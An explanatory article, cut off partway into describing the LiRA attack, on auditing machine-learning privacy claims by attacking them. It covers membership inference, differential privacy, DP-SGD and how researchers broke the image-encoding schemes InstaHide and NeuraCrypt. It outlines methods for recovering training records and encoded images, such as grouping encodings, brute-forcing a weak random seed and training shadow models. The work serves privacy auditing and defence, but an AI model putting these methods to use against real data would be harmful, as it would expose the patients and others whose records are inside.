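# Testing the privacy claims of machine learning systems by attacking them

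## What it means to claim that a learning system is private

A training algorithm adjusts a machine learning model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of records, called the training data. Those records often describe people's illnesses, purchases, journeys or private messages. Whoever trains the model may publish it, sell access to it or build it into a product, and may promise that nobody can use it to learn about the people in the records. Such a promise is a privacy claim, a statement that a system prevents a specified kind of adversary from learning a specified kind of information about its data. Researchers test privacy claims through audits, in which they attack the system as an adversary would and measure how often the attack succeeds.

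Privacy claims vary widely in how specific they are. NIST, the United States standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify an individual in a database. This guarantee is hard to test because it does not specify an adversary or a measure of success. In March 2025, NIST finished guidelines for evaluating claims based on differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that most audits in the research literature use as their standard.

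### How a model can reveal its training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its cancer patients, to help doctors choose drug doses, and lets outsiders query it. Even if the model never prints a name, somebody who already has a man's age, weight and blood results can type them in. If the model responds the way it does to its training records, the man was probably one of those patients, which means he has or had cancer and was treated at this hospital. The list of patients in the training data is therefore sensitive even if nobody recovers any of their medical records. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used the medical case to explain why their attack mattered, and *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023), on the dangers of open-source models, uses a hospital cancer model as its example.

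The attack works because models often behave differently on records from their training data, for instance by giving more confident answers. Shokri and colleagues tried it on classifiers that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail records. Its median accuracy in telling training records from other records was 94% for Google's classifiers and 74% for Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. On Texas hospital discharge records it was right more than 70% of the time.

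Membership in the training data often becomes detectable because of overfitting, which means that a model performs much better on its training data than on new data. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018) proved that overfitting is enough to make membership detectable. They also showed that it is not necessary, by tampering with the training algorithm to produce image classifiers that predicted almost as well as normally trained ones but still revealed which examples were in the training data. Good performance on new data therefore does not show that a model is private.

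A model can reveal something about a person without leaking its training data. If it learns that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease, anyone can use that finding to make inferences about people with the trait, including people whose records were not in the training data. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this, and they ask only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

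Separating the two is hard, particularly with medical records, where one diagnosis often predicts the next. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the hospital histories of 228,508 patients and asked it to continue partial histories. It did better the more history it had, but this was also true for patients outside the training data, and the gap between the two groups never rose above 0.7 percentage points. So they trained a second model after adding to each patient's record a random label, A or B, that medical knowledge could not predict. Researchers call data planted for this purpose a canary. The model scored 0.549 at recovering the labels of training patients and 0.500 for other patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored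 1.000. The large model had memorised a little about its patients as a group, but too little for the attacks to expose any one of them reliably.

### What an adversary may try to learn

The attack on the cancer model is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts the attacks into one format, describes it as a game. A challenger trains a model and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the adversary either a training record or a fresh record from the same population, and the adversary guesses which it is.

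In attribute inference, the adversary has part of a training record and uses the model to fill in the rest. Stibbe and colleagues also ran this kind of audit. They prompted their model with just enough of a patient's history to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, left out a depression diagnosis, and counted how often the model's continuation included it. The diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for other patients, so the attack found no leak. Stibbe and colleagues caution that they deliberately kept the prompts short and that the diagnosis could fall outside the text the model generated.

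Reconstruction means recovering training records, in full or nearly so, from what a system releases. With generative models such as chatbots, it is called extraction, and the adversary gets the model to output passages of its training text. An untargeted extraction attack seeks any training text, while a targeted one seeks a particular secret. Auditors measure the risk of targeted extraction by planting a canary in the training data, such as a sentence containing a random four-digit PIN, then checking how much the model's outputs narrow down the digits.

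Membership inference is the least demanding of these attacks, because the adversary only has to decide whether a record was in the training data. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual argument for concentrating on it. If nobody can tell whether a record was in the training data, nobody can extract that record from the model, so a defence that stops membership inference also stops the stronger attacks. Yeom and colleagues proved a version of this for attribute inference. Anyone who can guess a missing attribute more accurately for training members than for other people can test membership by hiding an attribute they already know and checking whether the guess is correct.

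The argument that resistance to membership inference implies resistance to reconstruction requires both adversaries to know the same things. Salem and colleagues constructed a case in which a model resists membership inference but not reconstruction. This is possible because the adversary in the basic membership game knows only the general population, and the challenger picks the record at random, whereas the standard definition of reconstruction gives the adversary every training record except the one under attack. The argument does not cover property inference, which targets facts about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women. Protecting individual records does not prevent this attack.

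Some researchers doubt that membership inference measures harm. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) gives the example of a lung cancer dataset. The usual experiment draws members and non-members from the same pool, so if everyone in the pool has lung cancer, finding out who was drawn reveals nothing new about anyone's health. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the adversary must already know a good deal about the person, though a successful attack can still reveal where that person received care. Both objections are fair as comments on harm, but they matter less when the claim under test is that nobody can detect a record's presence, because detection refutes that claim whether or not it hurts anyone.

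### The threat model

How hard any of this is depends on what the adversary knows, sees and can change. A threat model specifies these assumptions. With black-box access, the adversary sees only the final model's outputs, as a customer of an online service does. White-box access gives the adversary the weights or the individual steps of training. Salem and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

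Once a company puts a model on customers' phones or publishes the weights, every user has white-box access. If the training data is crowdsourced, any contributor can also plant records in it. A privacy claim holds only for the threat model it assumes, so a claim about black-box access doesn't cover an adversary who has stolen the weights.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a system's outputs. Training usually involves chance, so the same data can yield many different models, some likelier than others. The definition compares the chances with and without one record. A training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

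Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) caps the factor by which one record can make any outcome more likely. At ε = 0 the factor is 1 and the record makes no difference. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, roughly the probability that the limit set by epsilon does not hold. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advises keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. This is because an algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, and if δ were equal to one divided by the number of records, it would expose one person on average.

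The link to attacks comes from choosing S well. Let S be all the models that lead the adversary to answer "member". The left side of the inequality is then the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members correctly called members, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members wrongly called members. Rearranging gives the formula that auditors use:

(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε

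The table gives this calculation for three values of epsilon, with δ set to zero. The last column applies when half the records shown to the adversary are members.

| ε | Largest TPR-to-FPR ratio | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.01% FPR | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.23 | 1.23% | 0.012% | 55% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72% | 0.027% | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 30% | 99.97% |

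At ε = 0.21, the adversary can do little better than guess. At ε = 1, an adversary who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.72% of members. At ε = 8, the inequality permits an almost perfect attack unless the adversary wrongly accuses fewer than about one in 3,000 non-members. NIST's slides on the draft guidelines repeat the traditional rule of thumb that an epsilon of 1 or less is best. However, epsilon is an upper limit on leakage, so a model with a large epsilon may leak far less than the limit allows.

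The definition is appealing because it mentions no particular attack. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it also covers attacks that nobody knew of when the system went into use. Neither outside information nor further processing of the output weakens the guarantee, but it does depend on what counts as one record. Abadi and colleagues protected single labelled images, so a person who contributes fifty images gets much weaker protection than the stated epsilon suggests.

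### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues set out in 2016. Ordinary training, called stochastic gradient descent, takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the change to the weights that would most reduce the error on that example. It averages the gradients, moves the weights a little and repeats. An unusual record can produce a very large gradient and so noticeably affect the model. DP-SGD changes this procedure in three ways.

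1. Clip. The algorithm measures the length of each example's gradient and shrinks any that exceeds a threshold C down to length C. No record can then push the weights further than any other record is allowed to.
2. Add noise. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, enough to blur the contribution of any one example, before it updates the weights.
3. Account for the total. Each step uses the data again and costs some privacy. A procedure called a privacy accountant sums the cost over all the steps and gives the final epsilon for a chosen delta.

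The epsilon reported for a training run depends partly on how good the proof is. For 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with noise four times the clipping threshold and a delta of one in 100,000, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives an epsilon of about 1.26. The best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same run.

The proof also assumes a very strong adversary, who knows the training procedure, holds the weights and may control all the other training records. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), the standard analysis even assumes that the adversary sees the model after every training step, mainly because proof techniques are limited for the case where only the final model is released. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticises DP-SGD for protecting the weights when a deployed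 language model exposes only its outputs, and so defending against a stronger adversary than the model faces.

The guarantee is narrower than people may assume, because it covers training data but not what users type in later. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-2 Small, a small language model, after DP-SGD fine-tuning at epsilons of 2, 4 and 8. The experimenters took the model's internal activations for 1,500 new prompts and correctly matched each one to its prompt, at every epsilon. This doesn't show a failure of DP-SGD, because its guarantee doesn't cover prompts.

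### Three kinds of privacy claim

Some privacy claims come with a proof. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) presents a language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy (DP) from start to finish. The team released the weights for anyone to download and inspect, so the privacy claim cannot rely on keeping them secret. The team gives a mathematical bound on how much the model can reveal about any single training example.

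Heuristic defences rest on experiments or intuition. Shokri and colleagues tested several against their own attack, including reporting only the likeliest few answers, rounding the confidence scores, and regularisation, a family of techniques that reduce overfitting. It is plausible that each of these makes an attack less successful, but none limits how well a future attack might do. Synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones, is also a heuristic defence unless its makers used DP. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a dangerous misconception that such data is private by nature, since the model may reproduce near-copies of real records.

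The remaining claims concern schemes that encode the data before training, so that a hospital could give scrambled images to an outside company and keep the originals. The best-known example is InstaHide, which blends private images with others and randomly flips the signs of pixel values. The adversary may see the encoded records as well as the model, and privacy depends on how hard it is to undo the encoding. The encoding must hide the original images but keep enough of them for a model to learn from, and these goals are in tension.

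### Why a proved guarantee still needs testing

For heuristic defences and encoding schemes, attacks supply most of the evidence about privacy. Attacks are also useful for systems that come with a proof, because the proof describes an algorithm on paper and the code may not implement it correctly. NIST's *Differential Privacy Bugs and Why They’re Hard to Find* traces the problem to this implementation step. A program that adds too little noise gives no error message, and the model it produces simply looks better.

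Tramèr and colleagues call errors in DP code and proofs surprisingly common. Their own example was a training method with a claimed epsilon of 0.21, whose clipping code miscalculated the noise. Annamalai and colleagues cite manual checks of the sparse vector technique, a basic DP algorithm for answering a series of queries, which found that most of the published versions were not differentially private at all. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 violations of the stated guarantees. They looked for private data leaking into code that should not depend on it, underestimates of how much one record can change a result, noise on the wrong scale, and defects in the basic noise-adding routines.

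A correct proof can also describe a slightly different procedure from the one people run. The analysis of DP-SGD assumes that each example enters each batch by an independent random draw. Abadi and colleagues wrote in the original paper that in practice, for efficiency, one shuffles the data and cuts it into batches. Annamalai and colleagues report that tight theory for shuffling is still missing, so a developer who shuffles may quote an epsilon that was calculated for independent draws.

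Programmers can check code without attacking it. They can write it in special languages that verify privacy automatically, but that often means rewriting an entire system, and few have done so. Cebere and colleagues run a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers each time, and look for internal values that differ when they should not. This pinpoints the faulty component, but it requires the source code. An attack needs only what the threat model gives the adversary, and it tests the proof, the code and their assumptions together.

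## When a privacy scheme counts as broken

An attack can refute a privacy claim only if the claim rules something out. If a hospital publishes encoded scans and promises only that the encoding protects patients' privacy, it can respond to any attack by saying it meant privacy in some other sense. If it instead promises that nobody holding the encoded scans can tell which of two candidate scans was encoded, an attacker can disprove the claim by picking the right scan well over half the time.

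In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) treats falsifiable claims as a requirement for doing science. On this view, a privacy claim should state that nobody can learn a given property of the training data under given conditions, so that an experiment could show it to be false. Carlini wrote the essay after helping to break InstaHide, an image-encoding scheme, and then seeing it win a prize.

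### Privacy games

Cryptographers make security claims precise by writing them as games between a challenger, who runs the scheme, and an adversary. The rules specify who chooses the data, what the adversary sees and what counts as winning. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus the probability of winning by guessing blindly.

*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines three such games for instance encoding, the paper's term for schemes that, like InstaHide, encode the data before training. The table lists them alongside the membership game described earlier.

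| Game | Who picks the records | What the adversary sees | How the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing two datasets | The adversary picks all of them, including two rivals with the same label; the challenger's coin decides which rival goes in | The whole encoded dataset | By naming the rival that went in |
| Distinguishing two encodings | The adversary picks two rivals with the same label; the challenger draws the rest at random | One encoding | By naming the rival behind it |
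| Membership inference | The challenger draws a record at random, from the training data or from the wider population | The record and the trained model | By telling which source it came from |
| Reconstruction | The data owner | The whole encoded dataset | By producing an image within a set distance of any original |

In the first two games, the adversary may choose awkward records and has to learn only one bit about them. The second can be easier than the first, because the adversary gets a single encoding that is certain to involve one of the candidates. In the membership game, the record is random and may be quite ordinary. In the reconstruction game, the adversary has no candidates to choose between and has to produce the picture.

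A claim to withstand the first game is therefore much stronger than a claim to withstand the last, and easier to refute. DP is a claim about the first game, with epsilon and delta limiting how well the adversary can do. Carlini and colleagues' version requires less than DP because the two candidate records must share a label. They describe resistance to reconstruction as arguably the weakest privacy anyone could expect, so a scheme that fails to resist it can claim little privacy.

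### InstaHide and the attack on its design

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) was designed to let hospitals and other data owners train a shared model without showing one another their images. It encodes an image in two steps.

1. Mix. The owner blends the private image with a second private image and with several public ones, taken from a large collection such as ImageNet, using random weights that add up to 1. The number of images in the blend is called k, and the authors recommended 4, 5 or 6. The labels of the two private images are blended with the same weights.
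2. Flip signs. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the owner multiplies each pixel of the blend by +1 or −1 at random.

Every encoding uses fresh images, weights and signs, and each private image gets a new encoding on every pass through the training data. The encodings look like coloured noise, but a neural network can learn from them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, models trained on encodings with k = 6 reached almost 90% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 94.8%, and the DP-SGD result that Huang and colleagues used for comparison was 72%. The scheme was attractive because it lost about five points of accuracy, while DP-SGD lost more than twenty.

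Huang and colleagues based their case for the scheme's security on an estimate of how much computation an attack would take. To decode a single encoding, an attacker would have to find out which public images were blended into it. With ten million public images and k = 4 there are about 10^14 combinations, and Huang and colleagues gave reasons to think that no method would do much better than trying them all. Because each private image has many encodings, an attacker might also start by working out which encodings come from the same image. They conjectured that this was hard too, on the evidence that simple statistics of the encodings of ten different images had overlapping distributions, which a standard statistical test could not easily tell apart.

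They then issued a public challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, using k = 6. An attack would succeed if it substantially recovered a significant fraction of the originals. They published neither the originals nor the public images used in the blends.

Carlini and colleagues solved the challenge in three stages. First they removed the signs by taking the absolute value of every pixel. This lost no information, because the encoding had already randomized the signs. Next they trained a neural network, on images of their own, to judge whether two encodings contained the same private image, and it was right 91% of the time. They ran it on every pair in the challenge, which took ten minutes, and used the results to sort the encodings into groups, one for each private image. They then corrected the groups with a second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group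 at once and was right 96% of the time.

The last stage relied on the encodings in a group sharing one private image and differing in nearly everything else. The attackers worked out most of the mixing weights from the blended labels. This gave them a large system of equations in which the public images acted as noise, and they searched for the private images that fit the equations with the least noise. The system has more unknowns than equations, so the solution cannot be exact, but all 100 recovered images were recognisable and close to the originals. The same program worked unchanged on encodings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

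Huang and colleagues had presented k as a parameter that the owner could raise for more security. Carlini and colleagues found that raising it instead helps their attack. As more public images go into a blend, their sum more closely resembles the random noise assumed in the last stage of the attack, and the reconstruction improves.

### The separate break of the code

The same team found a second attack, which exploited InstaHide's code rather than the scheme's design. A computer's random number generator calculates its numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. InstaHide's code used a common generator that is unsuitable for security work and had only 2^32 possible seeds, about 4.3 billion. Checking each seed took a tenth of a millisecond, so checking all of them took 120 processor-hours. The attackers spread the work over 100 processors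 and finished in a little over an hour.

With the seed, the attackers could replay every random choice the program had made and undo the sign flips exactly, which gave them better images than the first attack had. On CIFAR-10, where they also had the public images, they recovered the private ones pixel for pixel. Nobody outside the InstaHide team had the challenge's original images, so the attackers also used the results of the seed attack to check their first reconstruction. They say they built the seed attack only after finishing the rest of the work, so that it could not influence the main attack.

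The grouping attack breaks InstaHide's design, because it would work against any faithful implementation. The seed attack breaks one implementation, and a secure random number generator would stop it. The faulty DP libraries described earlier are also implementation breaks. A programmer can fix the code quickly, but a broken design has to be replaced. Neither remedy helps the people in the 100 images, because their encodings are already public.

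Carlini adds that the code was vulnerable only because it flipped signs at random, a step that gave no protection. Publishing the absolute values would have revealed exactly as much as publishing the flipped ones, and the seed attack would have had no signs to restore. The flipping made the scheme resemble the one-time pad, an encryption method with a proof of perfect secrecy, and made the pictures look more scrambled. Carlini's essay shows a cat that disappears under random flips but is plainly visible in the absolute values.

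### Two theorems about instance encoding

Carlini and colleagues also asked whether a better scheme could have succeeded, and proved two results about what useful encodings can hide.

The first covers any way of encoding a dataset. It assumes that models trained on the encodings reach at least 51% accuracy on ordinary data, slightly better than chance, and that the scheme works for at least two different labelling rules and for the reverse of a rule, as when "cat" and "dog" swap places. Under these assumptions, some adversary can choose two datasets of n examples that differ in a single example, whose label is the same in both, and tell their encodings apart with an advantage of roughly 1/(3n).

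The proof uses two datasets labelled by opposite rules. A model trained on one has to predict differently from a model trained on the other, or one of them would have accuracy below 51%. Anyone can therefore tell the two encoded datasets apart by training a model on whichever one they have and looking at its predictions. We can turn the first dataset into the second by changing one example at a time, in three stretches of n steps, each of which keeps to a single labelling rule. The changes across these 3n steps must together produce the whole difference between the two encoded datasets, so at least one step must account for at least 1/(3n) of it.

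An advantage of 1/(3n), where n is the number of examples, is a third of a percentage point for 100 examples and almost nothing for a million. Even so, it rules out a claim of cryptographic strength, which requires the advantage to be negligible. A scheme with this advantage could still satisfy DP, which allows a small, bounded advantage.

The second theorem gives the adversary a much larger advantage, but under stronger assumptions. It applies to schemes that, like InstaHide, encode images and labels separately. It assumes that there are many independent labelling rules, each splitting the images in half, and that the trained classifiers do better than chance on the encoded images themselves. The adversary trains a classifier for each rule, uses them all to predict labels for an encoded image, and compares the predictions with the labels of the two candidates. The advantage depends on the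 classifiers' accuracy and does not shrink as the dataset grows. A variant that needs only one labelling rule shows that either an adversary can distinguish the encodings or the scheme already contains a nearly perfect classifier that could be extracted.

Neither theorem implies that anyone can recover a picture, and Carlini and colleagues state that their results leave open the possibility of an encoding that resists recovery. It took an experiment to show that images encoded with InstaHide can be recovered. The second theorem does explain why the encodings contained information the attack could use. An encoding that a network can learn from has to keep some trace of the image, and the grouping stage of the attack detected that trace.

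### The argument over InstaHide

The attackers sent the InstaHide team a draft on November 3, 2020, and the team answered in public about a week later. In early December Bell Labs gave InstaHide second place in its annual prize, and Carlini published the essay, complaining among other things that the team had not withdrawn its entry. Two days later Carlini added a correction, explaining that the team had told the prize committee about the attack and that the committee knew of it when making the award.

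The InstaHide team first replied that they had never meant the scheme to be as strong as RSA, a standard encryption method. Carlini answered that the paper had not mentioned this until after the break, and called it moving the goalposts. The paper now includes this disclaimer, but in a version that also discusses the attack, so it cannot show what the team had said beforehand.

What the paper set out to protect matters more than the comparison with RSA. To argue that the whole training protocol is safe, Huang and colleagues suppose that the attacker has every encoding of every image. They conjecture that it would still be hard to tell which encodings share an original image. The attackers had all of these encodings and used a network to make that judgment with 91% accuracy, so the conjecture is false at any level of security.

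Carlini's charge that InstaHide made no refutable claim, apart from the challenge, is a little too strong. The paper's conjecture about grouping and its estimate of 10^14 combinations were both specific enough for an experiment to contradict, although the paper did not define privacy and "hard" is a vague word. Carlini's criticism of the paper's theorem is stronger. The theorem proves that some artificial set of images would be difficult to recover, which is the worst case for the attacker and does not help the owner of ordinary photographs. A DP proof, by contrast, covers every dataset.

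InstaHide's designers said that an attack needing hours of Google's computing power to recover 100 images was not yet worthwhile in the settings they had in mind. Carlini estimated that the attack took about 12 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost less than $20, and that the seed attack cost about $4. At 20 cents an image, the cost would not protect medical scans. Most of the 12 hours went to training the first network, which can be reused on later targets.

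The authors had a better point about scale. They note that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images. Even the time for the simplest step, comparing all pairs of encodings, grows with the square. A collection of 50,000 images with 50 encodings each would have 250,000 times as many pairs as the challenge, so ten minutes of work would take almost five years on the same machine. An attacker could divide that work among many machines, but Carlini and colleagues ran their attack on 100 images at a time, and its success there does not establish what would happen on a large collection.

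The challenge supplied 50 encodings of each image. InstaHide's creators replied that one can train a model on public images first and then use the private ones for only ten passes, which produces fewer encodings and still gave 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They reported that the attackers conceded their method would probably fail in that case. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) confirms that the first attack gets much worse with around ten encodings per image. It also finds that the attack hardly works at all if the owner shifts, crops or rotates the private images before encoding them, as InstaHide's published code allowed.

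Luo and colleagues then built an attack for these conditions, and it broke the variants that had escaped an earlier attack. Their network for matching encodings gave most weight to the centre of each image, because shifting and cropping mainly spoil the edges. It was right 92% of the time when pixels moved by up to a tenth of the image's width and height, compared with 71% for the kind of network that Carlini and colleagues had used. A second network lined up the matched encodings and removed the noise, using neighbouring pixels to make up for the shortage of copies. They report recovering private images from far fewer than 50 encodings, with truer colours than before.

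If the owner trains a model in some other way and uses InstaHide only when submitting an image for a prediction, an attacker gets one encoding and has nothing to group it with. InstaHide's creators said that this use should remain completely secure. Carlini and colleagues tested it in a version of the attack paper written after the prize. They trained a network to guess the missing signs, much as other networks add colour to black-and-white photographs. They then searched the public collection for the image most similar to the result, subtracted it, and repeated. Out of 100 encodings with k = 4, they found all three public images in 69% of cases and at least two in 85%. When they found all three, subtracting them left a nearly perfect copy of the private image. The number of steps in the search is proportional to the size of the public collection, which is far below 10^14.

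That refutes the claim of "completely secure", but the test favoured the attackers. They knew the full set of public images, which held only 9,900 pictures, and each blend contained one private image where InstaHide normally uses two. Huang and colleagues had tried a similar pipeline with k = 6, blending in random crops from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The sign-guessing network corrected only half of the flipped pixels, and a search for the hundred most likely public images found a correct one about 5% of the time. Luo and colleagues go further and call recovery from one encoding impossible, but their attacker does not have the public images. So the single-encoding attack works against a weak setting, but none of the published results discussed here shows it working against the recommended one.

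In federated learning, participants keep their data and send a central server only gradients. The four researchers who proposed InstaHide called this its typical use and said that the attack did not reach it, because the adversary would see gradients and not encodings. That is true, but Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), a team that includes all four, acknowledge in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that nobody had evaluated either the scheme or the attack in that setting. They found that the best existing method for recovering images from gradients relied on information that participants need not share, such as the labels of the private images. Combining several defences weakened the method further, even when the attacker had that information.

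Those findings support federated learning with sensible precautions. They give less support to InstaHide, because its original security argument was that anyone who could break the protocol could also break the encoding, and that the encoding was hard to break. Now that the encoding has been broken, that argument no longer supports using InstaHide in federated learning, and the remaining evidence comes from experiments with the gradient attacks available at the time. The paper also suggested that, outside federated learning, participants with little computing power could send their encoded images straight to the server, which is the situation the challenge represented.

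### NeuraCrypt

A year later, Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) published *NeuraCrypt*, a scheme for hospitals that did much of what Carlini had asked for. A hospital encodes each X-ray with a neural network whose weights it draws at random and keeps secret. The network processes the image in small patches, marks each patch with a secret code for its position, and shuffles the patches. The hospital then publishes the encoded patches with the diagnoses. Models trained on encoded X-rays from two hospitals, each with its own secret network, scored as well on average as models trained on the raw images.

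Yala and colleagues defined privacy against an adversary, Eve, who knows every possible image and its label, knows how likely the hospital is to hold any given set of images, and has unlimited computing power. A scheme is perfectly private if Eve can learn nothing about the hospital's images from the encoded images that she could not learn from the published labels. They proved that such a scheme exists, in which the hospital picks at random among all the ways of swapping each possible image for another with the same label. No hospital could do this in practice, since it would need to know the correct label of every possible image, so they use the random neural network as a substitute.

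They also wrote that the guarantee does not extend to their implementation and that their own attack tests could not prove the implementation private. In those tests, an attempt to imitate the secret network did worse than always guessing the average output. An attempt to read a diagnosis from the encodings scored 52, where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for a simpler encoding. They issued two challenges and invited others to do better.

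In the first challenge, Alice encodes a set of images and shuffles the encodings. Bob receives the original images and the shuffled encodings and has to match them. If the scheme is secure, he should get one match right on average, by luck, however many images there are. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine.

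Carlini and colleagues started with a network that could tell whether an original patch and an encoded patch belonged together 70% of the time. Pooling the patches of a whole image raised its accuracy to 98%, but with 14,643 candidates, a 2% error rate still flags nearly 300 wrong images. The first matching was therefore right for only about 2% of the images. But every image had gone through the same secret network with the same position codes, so the correct matches shared a consistent pattern and the errors did not. Using the rough matching to work out how the patches had been shuffled raised the share of correct matches to 50%, and repeating the process raised it to 100%. Carlini and colleagues describe this as boosting a 1% advantage into a complete break. They could also extract a working copy of the secret network, which would expose any images the hospital encoded with it later.

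In a reply printed in full in the attack paper, Yala and colleagues accept that NeuraCrypt is insecure in the first challenge and blame one component, ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. They call the first challenge a stepping stone, because nobody who already has all the original images has a reason to attack the encodings. They care about the second challenge, which remains unsolved. There the attacker has the encodings and other public X-rays, but not the originals.

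Carlini and colleagues reply that a scheme meeting NeuraCrypt's own definition would have survived the first challenge. They are right, because the definition sets no limit on what Eve may know in advance about the hospital's images. It therefore covers an adversary who knows which images the hospital holds but not which encoding belongs to which image. Carlini and colleagues also note that a real attacker could easily obtain a few originals by going to the hospital for a scan and asking for a copy.

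Their objection to the second challenge is weaker. They construct an absurd scheme that publishes the raw image beside a random string, and prove that it would pass because nobody could predict the strings for new images. Yala and colleagues respond that recovering the original data also counts as a win, in which case the scheme fails. The attackers used the rule that awards points for imitating the encoder, while the defenders had in mind a sentence in the challenge that allows either result. The defenders had taken care to define their terms, but they left the winning condition open to both readings.

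ReLU was part of the published architecture, so this attack broke NeuraCrypt's design. It did not break every scheme that encodes images with random networks, and Yala and colleagues were right to ask for a proof before anyone called the whole approach hopeless. Carlini and colleagues offer a proof that any encoding with the ideal scheme's two main properties must already contain the classifier that the hospital hoped others would learn. This rules out the ideal that NeuraCrypt was approximating, but it does not show that every weaker substitute can be broken.

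### What makes an attack a break

In both cases the attackers won a game that the scheme's own authors had set, on data those authors had encoded, at settings they had recommended. Such an attack breaks the scheme. Proposing a narrower use afterwards makes a new claim, which may be true but needs its own statement and tests. Where the authors have set no game, attackers have to choose a definition of privacy themselves. The fairest choice is the weakest definition that anyone would still call privacy, because a scheme that fails it also fails the stronger ones.

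When a privacy claim depends on the attacker's limited computing power but names no budget, it is hard to decide whether an attack that needs a lot of computation breaks it. InstaHide's designers thought a few hours of processing was a lot, while Carlini thought it was trivial. A claim that an attack would cost at least a million dollars per image would have settled the matter. The budget also has to allow for future attacks, since a hospital cannot withdraw scans that others have copied. Carlini and colleagues accept that NeuraCrypt is safe for now when an attacker has only the encoded images, but a better attack in ten years would expose everything published in the meantime. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its bound holds however much computing power the attacker has.

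It is also hard to decide whether partial recovery counts as a break. The InstaHide team first described the reconstructed challenge images as roughly right, with unclear areas and shifted colours, and later called them high-fidelity. A face with the wrong skin tone is still recognisable, so the number of wrong pixels may be a poor measure of harm. The reconstruction game deals with this by fixing a distance measure and a threshold in advance, but someone still has to choose ones that suit the data.

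Carlini and colleagues would treat any weakness as a break, as cryptographers do, because small advantages tend to grow. NeuraCrypt is good evidence that they grow when nothing limits how weak signals add up. Treating any weakness as a break would be wrong for DP, which permits a small advantage. At an epsilon of 0.21, the guarantee allows an adversary to be right 55% of the time, and it already accounts for every way of combining the evidence in the output. A weak attack on a DP system is a break only if it does better than the stated epsilon and delta permit.

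The last difficulty arises when the attacker assumes more than the claim allows. Such an attack does not break the claim, but it can show what the claim depends on. The single-encoding attack on InstaHide needs access to the collection of public images. Carlini and colleagues argue that this is within the threat model because InstaHide's designers call those images public, although the challenge kept them secret. If the images must stay secret for the scheme to work, they are part of the key, and an owner who draws them from a well-known collection reveals part of it.

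## How an attack's success is measured and mismeasured

Anyone could see from the recovered pictures that the attack on InstaHide had worked. A membership inference attack produces only guesses, some of which are right by luck, so auditors measure its success as a rate. A badly chosen rate can hide a leak or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

A model's loss on a record measures how wrong its answer is, and training on the record usually lowers that loss. The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues studied, calls a record a member of the training set if the loss is below a fixed threshold. This ignores that some records are harder than others. A model may have a very low loss on a clear photograph of a car even if that photograph wasn't in its training set, and a high loss on a mislabelled photograph that it trained on.

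*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduces LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that judges each record separately. LiRA tests whether the target model's answer on a record looks more like that of a model trained with the record or one trained without it. To find out what each kind of answer looks like, the auditor trains shadow models, some with the record and some without it, to imitate the target model. Shokri and colleagues had introduced shadow models, but they used them to train one classifier for all records.

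1. Train the shadow models. The auditor draws many random training sets from data like the target's and trains a model on each, so that half the models have trained on the record and half have not.
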